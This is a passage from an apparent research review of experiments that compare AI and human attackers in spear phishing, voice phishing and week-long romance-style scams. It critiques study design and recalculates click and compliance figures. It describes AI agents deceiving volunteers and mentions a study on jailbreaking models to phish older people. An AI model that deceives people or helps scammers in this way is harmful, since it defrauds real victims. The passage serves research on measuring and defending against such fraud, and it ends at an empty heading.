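A fair comparison gives the human and AI attackers the same information, time, channel, sender and number of tries, or at least reports where these differ. Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2024) matched the information well in *Assessing AI vs Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks*. They collected details about volunteers' jobs, hobbies and social media posts, then gave the same details to GPT-4 and to 99 undergraduates in a cybersecurity programme at Brigham Young University. The students had learned about spear phishing but were not professionals. Twenty-five of the volunteers later ranked 12 text messages each, six by students and six by GPT-4, and marked the point in the ranking above which they would have clicked.

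The volunteers said they would click on 28.0% of GPT-4's messages and 21.3% of the students'. The odds of a click, meaning clicks divided by non-clicks, were 1.43 times as high for GPT-4, with a 95% interval from 0.85 to 2.45. The estimate favours GPT-4, but the interval includes the possibility that the students did slightly better. The volunteers judged printed messages in an interview, and Francia and colleagues trust the differences between messages more than the percentages.

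The **link and sender** can decide the result regardless of how well the messages are written. Most of the students (71%) left a placeholder instead of a link, while GPT-4 nearly always invented a plausible address. The researchers replaced the placeholders with shortened links, which ten of the 25 volunteers said they distrusted, so some of GPT-4's lead may come from its links. In Heiding and colleagues' experiment, the sender was the most common reason people gave for suspicion, so a more believable sender address in one group could have been mistaken for better writing. A study can avoid this by using the same link format and sender for the human and AI messages, unless choosing them is part of the skill being tested.

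The AI and the human attackers also have to use the same **channel**. Several volunteers in the text-message study said their employer would never text them about security or work. A message that fails as a text might succeed as an email, so comparing an AI's emails with a person's texts would mix the effect of the channel with the effect of using AI.

A message's topic can matter more than whether a person or an AI wrote it. Volunteers said they would click on 38% of messages about jobs, but only 19% of those about hobbies and 17% of those about social media posts. These gaps are about three times the size of the one between GPT-4 and the students. Francia and colleagues gave both sides the same mix of topics. An experiment that let one side write about work and the other about hobbies would mostly measure the effect of topic.

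The human time spent per target depends on how many people receive each email. IBM's team took about 16 hours over its email and ChatGPT took five minutes, but the human email went to 800 people. That is 72 seconds of work per recipient, and it would have been less if the team had sent the email to more people. Heiding and colleagues estimated the time needed for individual attention by researching and writing to four targets by hand, which took about 34 minutes each. They never sent those emails to the experiment's participants. The time saving they report, 92% for AI with human checks, is relative to this slow method, while the 54% click rate for experts comes from the shared email. Their profit model also assumes that experts spend 30 minutes per email. The time and click rate in a baseline should come from the same people doing the same work.

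The trial on university employees came closer to this with its small group of human-written personalised emails.

Human attackers in a study may also have different **incentives** from criminals. A criminal earns money only if the lure works, while a student completing a survey has little reason to polish a text message. Paying writers for each click would bring their incentives closer to a criminal's. The researchers running the experiment have incentives too. In the 101-person study, the same researchers wrote both the expert email and the AI's instructions, a template of more than 2,000 characters that drew on the same persuasion techniques. The AI's emails were therefore partly a product of the researchers' skill, and no human writer was trying to outperform the AI. Having outside writers produce the human emails would make the test stronger.

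The **number of attempts** covers both messages sent and drafts thrown away. In the 2023 study, the researchers resent the same email three days later to anyone who had not clicked, so the click rates come from up to two tries per person. They also tried several GPT-4 prompts before choosing one. Francia and colleagues limited this kind of selection by generating three messages per prompt and picking two at random. They also picked at random among the students' messages. If experimenters choose the best of ten AI drafts, the human writers should have the same chance to discard weak drafts.

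Finally, researchers have to decide whether the **human attackers may use AI**. Writers recruited today may draft with a chatbot unless someone supervises them, and the baseline would then already include much of the effect being studied. The attackers must work without AI if the goal is to measure what all AI adds, but they should have the older models if the goal is to measure what a new model adds.

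Letting humans edit the AI's work tests whether human help still adds anything. In Heiding and colleagues' experiment, a person checked every email in the fourth group and changed the text of about half, usually by only a word or two. That group and the group sent unedited AI emails each produced 14 clicks. Their click rates differed (56% and 54%) only because one group had 25 people and the other had 26.

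## Designing and reading a field trial

A field trial sends test emails to people's real inboxes and records how the recipients respond. Czybik and colleagues ran theirs at TU Braunschweig, a German university, and presented it at the USENIX Security conference in August 2026. It was the first large trial of emails that AI had tailored to each recipient. The paper gives enough detail to check its headline figures, two of which need correcting.

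### Who gets which email

The researchers' web search found public information about 4,010 of the 7,741 employees. The system had no information to personalise emails for the other 3,731, so the researchers randomly assigned each of them one of two generic emails, one written by a human and one by AI.

From the 4,010, they picked 100 at random to get personalised emails from a human. They sorted the rest into three groups of about equal size by the length of the AI's profile of each person, and picked 200 people at random from each for the generic emails. The remaining 3,310 got personalised emails from the AI. These are the clicks as a share of emails delivered:

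| Email | People with public information | People without | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised, human | 24 of 99 (24.2%) | none sent | 24 of 99 (24.2%) |
| Personalised, AI | 330 of 3,177 (10.4%) | none sent | 330 of 3,177 (10.4%) |
| Generic, AI | 18 of 264 (6.8%) | 47 of 1,471 (3.2%) | 65 of 1,735 (3.7%) |
| Generic, human | 14 of 283 (4.9%) | 65 of 1,635 (4.0%) | 79 of 1,918 (4.1%) |

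The trial assigned emails at random only within each of the first two columns, so it is fair to compare 10.4% with 6.8% but not with 3.7%. Most of the people behind the 3.7% figure had no public information available and may use email differently from the others.

Random assignment within one workplace also has a weakness, because colleagues can warn each other. Around 2,000 people got each generic email, so one person who recognised it could warn many others who had received the same one. A warning about a personalised email helps colleagues less, because theirs look different. This could explain some of the advantage of personalised emails. A criminal would benefit in the same way, so an estimate of harm should include this effect, but it doesn't mean that the text is more persuasive.

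### The human and AI writers

One senior researcher with expertise in phishing wrote all 100 of the human personalised emails. The researcher spent five minutes researching each target on five websites and two minutes writing, for a total of 11 hours and 40 minutes. The researcher had the same information as the AI and chose from the same invented senders, which makes these emails a much better comparison for the AI's than the single shared email in the 101-person trial by Heiding and colleagues.

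The AI side used three small open models. One with 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) pulled facts about the target from web pages. A second, with 14 billion, turned the facts into a profile. A third, also with 14 billion, picked the sender and wrote the email, after extra training on invented examples. Czybik and colleagues chose the models after quick tests and avoided elaborate prompts to represent an attacker with moderate resources.

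Producing emails for all 4,010 people took about 50 hours on one graphics card, or 45 seconds each. The researchers spent $20 on web searches and estimated that renting the card would cost about $100, for a total of 3 cents per email.

They reasonably treat their AI click rate as a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve, because when they tried ChatGPT on a few consenting people, it wrote better profiles than the small models did. They also treat the human rate as an upper bound for more advanced models, which doesn't follow. One person achieved that 24.2% rate in seven minutes per target, and a better model or a better writer could exceed it.

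### How many lures each group needs

Each person in the personalised groups got a different email, but everyone within a generic group got the same one. The researchers adapted the human-written generic email from a password-reset template the university had already used in training. For the AI-written one, they asked GPT-4o for three drafts and chose an invitation to a staff survey. The two generic emails therefore differed in topic as well as author, and the topic may have affected the results far more.

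Click rates can vary widely between phishing lures. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, a trial of anti-phishing training, Ho, Mirian and colleagues analysed ten simulated phishing emails sent to 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health over eight months. Click rates ranged from 1.8% for an Outlook password reset to 30.8% for a notice about vacation policy. A notice on a similar theme, enrolling for benefits, got 7.6%. Each lure went to more than 4,900 people, so chance explains very little of this variation. The training lowered the click rate by only 1.7 percentage points on average.

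Suppose an experimenter picked two of these ten lures at random, labelled one "human" and the other "AI", and sent each to 10,000 people. Of the 45 possible pairs, 33 differ by more than five points, so the experiment would usually find a large and statistically significant gap between "human" and "AI", even though the labels are arbitrary. Adding recipients would make the result look more certain but would reveal nothing more about how human and AI authors differ.

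Other workplaces show the same pattern. Rozema and Davis (2025) found that click rates rose from 7.0% to 15.0% as lures became harder to spot. *Different Seas Different Phishes* (2025) analysed more than 68,000 simulated phishing emails delivered at 36 organisations and found substantial differences between scenarios and between industries.

The vacation-policy email, which was the same for every recipient, also got more clicks than the personalised emails by the German university's phishing expert. The two workplaces differ too much for a direct comparison, but the result shows that generic phishing can be very effective. How much personalisation adds depends on the template the attacker would otherwise have sent, and an attacker who has tried several will presumably send the best one.

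Researchers can reduce this problem by matching the lures. *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* reports a trial with 9,129 university employees and three scenarios: a request from a supervisor, an offer of glasses for a coming solar eclipse, and a job offer. GPT-4 and a communications professional each wrote an email for every scenario from the same instructions. The researchers then adjusted the human emails to match GPT-4's in sender, subject, degree of personalisation and urgency.

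The two supervisor emails did about equally well, while GPT-4's eclipse email did significantly better than the human one. Matching the topics kept either side from winning by having an easier one. But it also removed any advantage the professional might have gained from a better idea for the lure, so the trial mainly compares wording. The trial used only three pairs of emails and one human writer, so the overall finding that AI was "as effective" could easily change with another three pairs.

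The largest of these template trials, Weinz and colleagues' *The Impact of Emerging Phishing Threats* (2025), tested ordinary phishing, QR codes and AI-written emails on 36,699 participants at three organisations. According to Czybik and colleagues, AI-written emails got click rates above 30%, particularly in smaller companies, and sometimes did better than traditional ones. This is good evidence that AI can write a template that works, but like the eclipse trial, it can't show what happens when AI writes a separate email to each person.

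### Filters and warnings

Czybik and colleagues put their server on the university spam filter's list of trusted senders so that the filter would not interfere. The 96% delivery rate for the AI's personalised emails therefore doesn't show that they could get past a filter. The researchers report separately that the university's security systems flagged only one of 3,949 emails. This suggests that the text contained little that those systems could detect, though they could still detect a real campaign by its links or server.

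Researchers can reasonably bypass the email filter to study how people react, but to estimate harm they still have to multiply the click rate by the chance that a message would reach the inbox.

Mistakes in delivering the test emails can ruin a comparison. At UC San Diego Health, a wrong setting led the email system to quarantine nearly all the test emails for one untrained group in each of two months. Ho and colleagues excluded those groups' data for the affected months. If they had kept it, the untrained employees would have seemed remarkably good at resisting phishing.

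The German employees also knew that an exercise was coming. The university's administration and personnel council, an elected body that represents staff, had insisted on a warning, which included links to training material and went out a week before the first test email. Czybik and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people clicked more when nobody had warned them, and conclude that their own rates are probably too low.

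That is probably right for each rate on its own, but the ratio between two rates could be wrong in either direction. The human-written generic email closely resembled emails from the university's previous training, so a reminder about training may have protected people from it especially well, which would exaggerate the gain from personalisation. But warned readers may also look harder for small errors in personal details, which would shrink the measured gain. Sending the same emails to an unwarned group would show whether the warning changed the ratio, but the council's condition ruled that out.

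### Counting the clicks

Security software often follows links in emails to check them, and a trial that doesn't filter out these visits will count them as clicks by people. UC San Diego Health had failed to switch off Microsoft's link checker for some of its campaigns, so Ho and colleagues removed every click that came from a Microsoft network. These visits could also bias a comparison of AI and human emails, because a scanner may treat the links in the two groups differently.

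A trial that sends each person a single email also measures only one attempt. At UC San Diego Health, 9.7% of employees had clicked at least once after the first month, and 56% had after eight months. An attacker who can keep trying will get clicks from many more people than the average click rate suggests.

Some trials, such as the eclipse trial, count both clicks and the people who typed data into the page behind the link, which is closer to a loss than a click is. By contrast, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Engineered Persuasion*, showed 180 US workers simulated phishing emails in a survey and only asked what they would do. The researchers acknowledge that people who know they are judging phishing emails may act quite differently at work.

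When a paper prints the counts, a reader should redo the division to check which denominator was used. Czybik and colleagues state that they divide by emails delivered, but their main figure for AI personalised emails, 10.0%, is based on emails sent. Dividing by emails delivered, as they do for their other rates, gives a slightly higher figure of 10.4%.

Dividing by emails delivered has its own problem, because it can remove different numbers, and perhaps different kinds, of people from the two groups. Among people with no public information, 88% of the human generic emails arrived but only 79% of the AI ones. Dead addresses can't explain this gap, because the researchers had split these people at random and both halves should have had about the same number. Something about the emails or the way the server sent them must have affected delivery. A paper can deal with this by reporting both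 rates.

Leaving out people who never read their email can inflate the click rate. Heiding and colleagues noted that only 60 of their 101 volunteers showed any activity, which meant clicking or claiming the reward for taking part within a week, and suggested that the true click rates might be higher. 44% of the volunteers clicked (44 people), but the rate rises to 73% if only the active ones are counted.

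The 73% is too high because everyone who clicked counts as active, while someone who read the email, ignored it and forgot about the reward counts as inactive. Ho and colleagues used a better rule and excluded employees who never logged in to their email system during the study. This keeps the people who read an email and did nothing.

### Consent, privacy and debriefing

A phishing trial has to deceive its participants, which conflicts with the usual rule that they should know what they are agreeing to. Heiding and colleagues had their university's ethics board review the plan, recruited volunteers who agreed to receive "targeted marketing emails", and told them the truth afterwards. The drawback was that these volunteers were expecting emails from strangers.

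The German employees did not consent and could not withdraw, because the trial was part of mandatory training. Neither institution had an ethics board, so the researchers sought approval from the data protection officers of both, as well as from the university's administration and personnel council. They argued that the trial added little risk, since the university would have sent generic phishing emails anyway and a person read every personalised email before it was sent. This argument doesn't cover the profiles, which ordinary training would not have required. The researchers protected those by processing all the data on local servers and deleting it afterwards. The need to run locally was also one reason the trial used small models.

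The personnel council insisted that clicks be recorded anonymously so that managers could not punish anyone. This made withdrawal impossible in practice, because the researchers could not identify a person's result to delete it. Czybik and colleagues present this as a compromise that other trials should not simply copy. People who clicked saw an explanation immediately, and everyone received one a week after the last email.

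UC San Diego Health sent employees no explanation after its exercises. Employees knew that exercises took place, but not when, and had been promised that the results would not affect their jobs. Untrained employees who clicked saw only an error page. The researchers received anonymous data from exercises the organisation was already running, and the university's review board decided that this did not count as research on human subjects.

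Researchers may decide that some lures are too risky to send even with safeguards. Francia and colleagues wanted to test emails that mentioned a real coworker and a shared project. Sending these to real workplaces could have harmed the coworkers and employers as well as the recipients, so they ran a survey instead. Evidence about real behaviour is therefore likely to be weakest for the most personal kinds of deception.

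### Recalculating the gain from personalisation

Czybik and colleagues report that personalisation raised click rates by a factor of 2.74. This matches the click rate for personalised emails (354 clicks on 3,276 emails, or 10.8%) divided by the rate for generic ones (144 clicks on 3,653 emails, or 3.9%). The personalised emails include the human-written ones, but they also use 2.74 to describe what an attacker gains from the AI.

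The larger problem is that everyone who got a personalised email had public information, while 85% of the generic emails went to people who had none. The paper nevertheless describes 2.74 as the gain "for users with public information".

People with public information were more likely to click even on the generic emails. They clicked on 32 of 547 (5.9%), compared with 112 of 3,106 (3.6%) for the others. One possible reason is that more of their mailboxes were in regular use. The fair comparison uses only people with public information:

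- AI personalised: 330 / 3,177 = 10.4%
- Generic, both emails together: (18 + 14) / (264 + 283) = 5.9%
- Ratio: 10.4 / 5.9 ≈ 1.8

For a ratio of two click rates, a / n₁ and b / n₂, a 95% confidence interval comes from multiplying and dividing the ratio by

exp(1.96 × √(1/a − 1/n₁ + 1/b − 1/n₂))

Here this factor is about 1.42, so the interval runs from about 1.25 to 2.5. Personalisation by AI very probably increased clicks, but the headline figure of 2.74 lies outside this interval. The ratio also depends on which generic email is used for comparison. It is 2.1 against the password reset and 1.5 against the AI's survey invitation.

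The gain also varied with the length of the AI's profile:

| Profile | AI personalised | Generic, both emails | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 136 of 1,073 (12.7%) | 10 of 183 (5.5%) | 2.3 |
| Medium | 128 of 1,062 (12.1%) | 12 of 181 (6.6%) | 1.8 |
| Long | 66 of 1,042 (6.3%) | 10 of 183 (5.5%) | 1.2 |

The ratios are rough because each generic rate is based on a dozen clicks or fewer. The drop to 6.3% is based on far more data and is not due to chance. Czybik and colleagues attribute it to the models, which they think paraphrased long profiles until the emails lost their personal detail. Emails in the long-profile group reused a slightly smaller share of the profile's words, with a median of 17% compared with 18% in the other groups. That difference is very small to explain the loss of half the clicks, and a short email can only contain a small part of a long profile.

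Another possibility is that people with long public profiles, such as professors, get so many dubious invitations that they distrust this kind of email. They clicked on generic emails about as often as other recipients did, so they don't seem to be more careful in general.

Bad information could also be the cause. In the survey by Francia and colleagues, participants supplied the details about their own jobs, and each further level of detail raised by 28% the odds that they would say they'd click. Wrong or vague details made them suspicious. A longer profile built from web searches gives a small model more chances to include a wrong detail. The German trial can't separate these explanations.

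### Why the two main trials disagree

The 101-person trial found AI and human experts level at 54%, while the German trial found the human far ahead. Almost everything about the two trials differed:

| | 101-person trial | German university |
|---|---|---|
| Human email | One shared by the group | One for each person |
| AI models | GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Open models with up to 14 billion parameters |
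| Starting information | Affiliation and field, from the participants | Email address |
| Recipients | Volunteers, mostly from universities | University employees |
| What they expected | Marketing emails | A phishing exercise |
| Size of human and AI groups | 24 and 26 | 99 and 3,177 |

The warning and the choice of recipients affected every group in a trial, so they help explain why the German click rates were lower overall. They could explain the human's lead only if wariness reduced clicks on the AI's emails more than on the human's. This is possible, since the small models sometimes got facts wrong and wary employees are more likely to notice.

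The human email and the AI models are more likely causes. In the German trial, a human wrote to each person individually, and the AI was weaker than the best available. Both changes favour the human, and because they were made together, we can't tell how much each contributed. The AI in the smaller trial also started with better information and had a long, carefully developed prompt. To separate these causes, a single trial would have to randomly assign people from the same population to four kinds of email: one from a strong model, one from a weak model, one a human wrote for that person, and one a human wrote for everyone in the group.

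Some of the disagreement could also be due to chance. In Germany, the click rate on delivered emails was 2.3 times as high for the human's emails as for the AI's. That ratio can't apply to the smaller trial, where the AI's rate was 54%, because it would put the human experts' rate at 124%. Odds avoid this problem. The odds of a click in Germany were 2.8 times as high for the human's emails, and the same odds ratio in the smaller trial would put the experts' rate at about 76%. Their actual rate was 54%. With groups this small, chance alone would produce a disagreement of that size about one time in ten.

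The German result is the stronger evidence on how small models compare with a skilled person who writes to each target. Neither trial shows how the best current models would compare with such a person.

### How many people a trial needs

The size of the smallest group limits how precisely a trial can measure a difference. In Germany the human led the AI by 13.9 points, with a margin of error of 8.5, and nearly all of that margin comes from having only 99 human-written emails. Another 100 human-written emails would have taken about 12 hours and cut the margin to about 6 points, while another 3,000 AI emails would have barely changed it.

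Showing that AI is "on par" with humans takes even more participants, and the right method is an equivalence test. The researchers decide in advance what gap is too small to matter, say five points, and claim equivalence only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies within five points of zero. This limits the chance of wrongly claiming equivalence to 5%.

If both true click rates are p and the largest acceptable gap is d, the number of people needed in each group is about

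n = 2p(1 − p) × (1.645 + 1.282)² / d²

The 1.645 comes from the 5% error limit. The 1.282 gives the trial 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of showing equivalence when the two rates really are equal. With a gap of five points:

- at a 10% click rate, n = 2 × 0.10 × 0.90 × 8.57 / 0.0025 ≈ 620
- at a 54% click rate, n = 2 × 0.54 × 0.46 × 8.57 / 0.0025 ≈ 1,700

If the two observed rates were identical, about 540 people per group would be enough at rates near 50%, or about 770 with the stricter 95% interval. But observed rates usually differ by chance even when the true rates are equal, so the planned groups need to be larger than this.

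An allowed gap of five percentage points is also large when only 10% of people click, because an AI with half the human's success rate would be right at the limit. Reducing the allowed gap to one point raises the required sample size to about 15,400 people per group.

These numbers ignore the differences between lures. If each group uses k shared emails, and the true click rates of such emails have a standard deviation of s, the variance of the difference between the groups is

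2 × (s²/k + p(1 − p)/n)

Adding people shrinks only the second term. Click rates for the ten lures at UC San Diego Health had a standard deviation of about 10 points. With that much variation, a trial would need at least 69 different emails per group to show equivalence within five points, however many people received them. Matching the topics should help a great deal. If it cut the standard deviation to 3 points, 20 emails and about 890 people per group would be enough at a 10% click rate.

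Writing a separate email to each person avoids the problem, because the number of emails then grows with the number of people. At seven minutes per email, the human-written emails for 620 people would take about 72 hours. If one person wrote them all, the trial would still test only that person. Ten writers with 62 targets each would take the same total time, and their results would also show how much writers differ.

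## Testing deception that takes days of conversation

A trial that sends one email and counts clicks can't measure how well a scammer keeps a target talking. In romance-baiting, the scammer can lose the target on any day of a conversation that lasts weeks, and small daily differences compound. If 95% of the people talking to a scammer on one day are still talking the next, about 21% remain after 30 days. At 90%, only 4% remain. The better conversationalist keeps about five times as many people after a month but only about 1.5 times as many after a week, and a test of the opening message might find no difference.

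### What to measure

Estimating uplift for such a scam takes several measurements:

- **Continued contact:** the share of everyone approached who still replies on each day.
- **Trust:** the same short questionnaire, repeated during the conversation.
- **Compliance:** the share of targets who carry out a request, confirmed by a record of the action and not just a promise.
- **Handover:** the share of trusting targets who stay when a "closer", the specialist who takes the money, replaces the person they have been talking to.
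- **Operator hours per victim:** all the human time spent, including time on people who never pay, divided by the number who do.

Researchers who measure trust only at the end of a study can't tell when it formed or what nearly broke it. *Memory-Driven Self-Disclosure and Relational Turning Points* (2026) shows that daily measurement is practical. In that study, 24 university students spoke with an AI agent in ten daily sessions and answered ten questions after each one, and the researchers collected almost 95% of the possible answers. In a scam study, though, asking people every evening how much they trust a new friend might make them suspicious.

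### How scam compounds divide the work

The most direct evidence on these scams comes from Gressel and colleagues, who interviewed 145 insiders and five victims between 2022 and 2025. Of the insiders, 115 were low-level scammers, mostly survivors of trafficking, and 30 had other roles, such as team leader, money launderer or AI specialist. The researchers found many of them through charities and survivor networks, so the sample probably underrepresents people who are content to stay in the business.

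Their paper reports that 87% of scam labour consists of scripted conversation and could therefore be automated. This figure comes from one division of about 300 people in Myanmar. The researchers mapped it using floor plans that trafficked workers had sketched and staffing data that personnel staff confirmed. About 260 people found targets and built trust, while the rest managed the operation, closed the scams, laundered money and ran the technology. Other compounds may have a different ratio, but this division of labour seems common, since 127 of the 145 insiders described systematic handovers.

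The workers follow detailed playbooks under strict quotas and threats of violence. One survivor described copying and pasting scripted dialogue after extensive training in how to give the target "emotional value". Standard scripts let a compound use people with no experience of fraud and make the work easier to hand to a language model.

### A week of texting with a human and an AI

To test whether a model could do this work, Gressel and colleagues enrolled 32 volunteers from the first author's university and its networks, of whom 22 finished. They told the volunteers that the study was about how people form relationships online. For seven days, each volunteer texted with two partners on WhatsApp, for at least 15 minutes a day with each, without knowing that one was an AI agent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote most of the agent's messages, and other software gave the agent a memory and humanlike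 timing.

The human partners came from the same university, had six hours of training over two days, and chatted as part of their regular work. The paper says they lacked the months of practice that real scammers have, although Greenberg (2026), in *AI Scammers Are Better at Building Trust Than Humans*, calls the human "an expert in romance scams". The human and AI partners had similar invented personalities, followed a seven-day agenda based on scam playbooks, and kept the conversation platonic.

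On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless phone app. Compliance was 46% for the AI and 18% for the humans, which implies 10 and 4 of the 22 volunteers. The AI sent a shortened link to its app, but the paper doesn't say whether a click, an installation or a promise counted as compliance. Greenberg writes that the volunteers "agreed" to download the apps.

The human and the AI also used different pretexts. The human recommended a puzzle app, while the AI asked for help with a productivity app that its character had supposedly worked on and had first mentioned two days earlier. The researchers told Greenberg that two identical requests would have made people suspicious. But doing a friend a favour is a better reason to install an app than a casual recommendation, so the pretext may explain part of the gap. Swapping the two apps for half the volunteers would have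 shown how much of the gap it explained.

Chance could also explain some of it. Because everyone dealt with both partners, the test depends on how many people complied with only one of them, which the paper doesn't report. If all four people who complied with the human also complied with the AI, then six people complied with only the AI and none with only the human. A fair coin would produce a split that uneven, in either direction, about 3% of the time. If nobody complied with both, the split was ten to four, and a coin would produce one at least that uneven 18% of the time. The probability falls below the usual 5% threshold only if all four complied with both.

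The evidence on trust is firmer. Volunteers rated the AI 3.78 out of 5 on average and the humans 3.31. If people trusted both equally, a gap this large would occur less than 1% of the time (p = 0.007). The AI's lead was clearest on emotional trust and a sense of connection. The difference on reliability, which included keeping promises, could more easily be due to chance (p = 0.076). This weaker evidence on reliability may matter for investment fraud, because a victim who feels understood still has to believe that the investment is real.

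### From volunteers to victims

The study supports the fairly narrow conclusion that an AI from early 2025 could keep up a friendship by text for a week and win more trust than lightly trained university staff could. Several features of the design make the compliance rates a poor guide to real scams.

The volunteers had to chat every day to earn their payment, so the study couldn't measure whether they would have kept replying by choice. Ten of the 32 withdrew, which the paper attributes to time commitment or lack of interest. A target who loses interest is a failure for a scammer, and if all ten withdrawals count as failures, the AI succeeded with 31% of the volunteers and the humans with about 13%.

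The instructions also told volunteers that their partners would introduce themselves as part of the study team. A university had therefore in effect vouched for both partners, an advantage that a stranger who texts a "wrong number" doesn't have.

Having two partners at once may have widened the gap. Volunteers sent 70–80% of their messages to the AI, and a very attentive partner can make an ordinary one seem dull. Assigning the AI and human partners to separate groups of volunteers would avoid this. If the true rates were 46% and 18%, about 40 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At 15 minutes a day with each volunteer, the human partners would need at least 70 hours to chat with their group of 40.

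The AI's lead could be smaller or larger against trained, coerced workers. Gressel and colleagues think the human partners in their study were less effective than a syndicate's workers, who have more experience and face punishment for failing. But real workers divide their attention among many more people. The volunteers were probably more comfortable with technology than many victims, which may have made them harder to deceive.

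Sending money is a much larger step than installing an app. Gressel and colleagues say that their 46% figure doesn't predict financial loss, and their trial didn't hand volunteers over to a second person who would ask for money. Researchers could test this more safely by giving each volunteer $50 of study money to keep or entrust to the partner, then introducing a second person who asks for it. This would still be a long way from persuading someone to part with their savings, but it would test the handover and the request for money, which the app request left out.

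Volunteers might also have behaved differently if they had been warned. According to Greenberg, only one realized without being told that a partner was an AI. Once the researchers revealed that one of the two partners was an AI, 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly picked which one. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight, but it also suggests that there were clues people could have used if they had been looking.

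### Cheap labour as the alternative

A gang without an AI agent can use trafficked workers, who already reach large numbers of people. Kinetz (2026), in *Four days to make victims fall in love*, reports on Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, whom traffickers took to a scam centre in Myanmar. He said he typically chatted with more than 100 people at once, across dozens of profiles. Records he smuggled out show some 50,000 targets in a month, in at least 17 countries. A worker with 100 active chats can spend an average of 36 seconds an hour on each.

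His software already used American AI models, so a new AI agent would have to improve on a worker with AI assistance.

Replacing that worker may not be profitable yet. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that trafficked labour was still cheaper than model access. Compounds also collect ransoms, which they would lose if they automated the work. One survivor's family had paid $40,000. For now, gangs are more likely to use AI to let each worker handle more chats. Some of the 34 insiders who discussed AI described pilots in which one worker used a model to draft replies to several victims at once, though fewer than 35% reported such automation.

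How much this raises harm depends on the closers. In an invented example, each handover takes 20 hours of conversation, including time spent on people who drop out, and 5 hours of a closer's work. One handover in five ends in a loss, so each victim takes 125 human hours. If AI does all the conversation, each victim takes 25. The gang could keep the saving as profit and deceive no more people than before. Or it could retrain everyone as closers and reach five times as many victims, if the new closers were as good as the old ones and targets who had befriended an AI paid as often. If those targets paid half as often, it would reach 2.5 times as many.

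Using AI to deceive people in more languages would count as target uplift. The insiders' translations covered Arabic, Spanish, Portuguese and several other languages. One worker who spoke no English preferred ChatGPT to Google Translate because it could convey different emotional tones. Since that worker could have used Google Translate instead, the uplift is only the extra victims gained through better translation.

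AI could also reduce scam operations' **exposure to raids**. Compounds are large, visible and hard to move. Marketplace's *Inside a Cambodian cyber scam compound* (2026) reports that the United States has pressed Cambodia to close them and issued 146 sanctions, and it describes one site that its occupants abandoned in January. Erin West, a former prosecutor who runs an anti-scam organisation, told Greenberg that with AI the same work could happen in a two-bedroom apartment. If so, AI would add harm by sustaining operations that police would otherwise have shut down, even if it was no more persuasive than the workers. No conversation trial would detect this effect. Estimating it would require data on how often compounds close, how long they stay closed and how much of the fraud moves elsewhere.

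### Experiments with phone calls

Phone scams are shorter than romance-baiting, but they also depend on how the caller responds. The N.C. Department of Information Technology's *‘Vishing’ Is a Growing Social Engineering Threat* (2026) cites a finding by Mandiant, a security company, that voice phishing overtook email phishing as a way to break into organisations in 2025. Mandiant attributes the effectiveness of voice phishing to a live person directing the conversation, so the main alternative to an AI caller is a human caller.

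The largest test of live AI calls among these studies did not include human callers for comparison. In *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*, 240 people recruited online played a company secretary and each took three calls from an AI system. Two calls were innocent, and one sought a secret such as a password. The AI system got the secret from 124 people (52%). The researchers split participants into four groups of 60 and gave each group a more explicit warning than the one before. The number who disclosed the secret fell from 46 in the first group to 35, then 23, then 20 in the last group, which was told that phone scammers had attacked the company before.

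Participants lost nothing by revealing a fictitious password, and a person playing a secretary may feel obliged to help. These rates are therefore weak evidence of how real employees would behave, but the fall suggests that warnings help. Longer calls succeeded slightly less often, perhaps because people had more time to notice the deception, or because resistance made the calls longer.

*Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks* (Heiding, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2026) did include human voices. In the study, 4,100 US adults judged recordings or transcripts of scam calls, and 16.5% would or might have complied. The rate reached 36% for scams involving a relative in distress. People rated the best AI voices about as highly as human ones, and the caller's persuasiveness was the best predictor of compliance. But participants never had to answer the caller, so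 the survey can't show whether an AI would handle an awkward question as well as a person would.

The researchers conclude that the main danger is cheap automation, because a scam operation that paid human callers US wages would lose money. US wages are the wrong baseline for a scam compound that pays its callers little or nothing, so AI could save it much less than the comparison suggests.

Giving human and AI speakers the same script better isolates the effect of the voice. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) does this with scam scripts, but it tests whether listeners can tell which voices are AI. People can obey a voice they suspect is AI or hang up on one they recognise as human, so a study of harm would need to test whether listeners do what the speaker asks.

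A familiar voice may matter more than a realistic one. *You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025) tested calls that combined a relative's or friend's cloned voice with that person's phone number. The 14 participants, in seven pairs, found the combination highly persuasive. The study didn't test the voice or the number alone, so it can't separate the effect of the cloned voice from that of the faked number, which doesn't require AI.

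### Evidence on older adults

The best benchmark for scam calls to older people involved no AI. In *Vulnerability of Older Adults to Government Impersonation Scams*, Yu, Mottola and colleagues (2023) targeted 644 people in the Chicago area whose average age was almost 86. The participants belonged to a long-running study of ageing but did not know about this experiment. The researchers invented a government agency and used letters, emails and a live caller to warn participants about suspicious activity affecting their benefits.

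Only 203 people answered a call or rang the agency. Of these, 106 gave personal information or engaged without scepticism, which is 52% of those who spoke to the agency but 16.4% of everyone targeted. About 12% of everyone targeted gave personal information, and close to 5% gave the last four digits of their Social Security number. Yu and colleagues think a real scam would succeed more often because it would use the name of a real agency.

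The 52% measures something different from the AI caller's success rate with the pretend secretaries, which was also 52%. Many of the older people engaged without revealing anything sensitive, while the secretaries had volunteered to answer calls and had only fictitious secrets to protect. A direct comparison of AI and human callers would randomly assign one or the other to people like those in Chicago, and count both those who never pick up and those who reveal something.

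*Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) reports that 12 of 108 older volunteers (11%) clicked on at least one of the 268 AI-written emails sent. The study included no human-written emails for comparison.

LaRubbio, Lanter and colleagues (2025), in *Intergenerational Support for Deepfake Scams Targeting Older Adults*, held focus groups with 37 people aged 65 or over about scams that imitate relatives. The participants often relied on people they trusted to help them spot fraud. When those people are relatives, a scammer could clone their voices, so a trial that isolates older participants from their families would miss both a common defence and a way to exploit it.

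## From a click to a financial loss

The conversion rate is the share of clicks that end in a gain for the attacker. It is much harder to measure than the click rate, because most experiments stop at the click and criminals rarely share their records.

### The steps after the click

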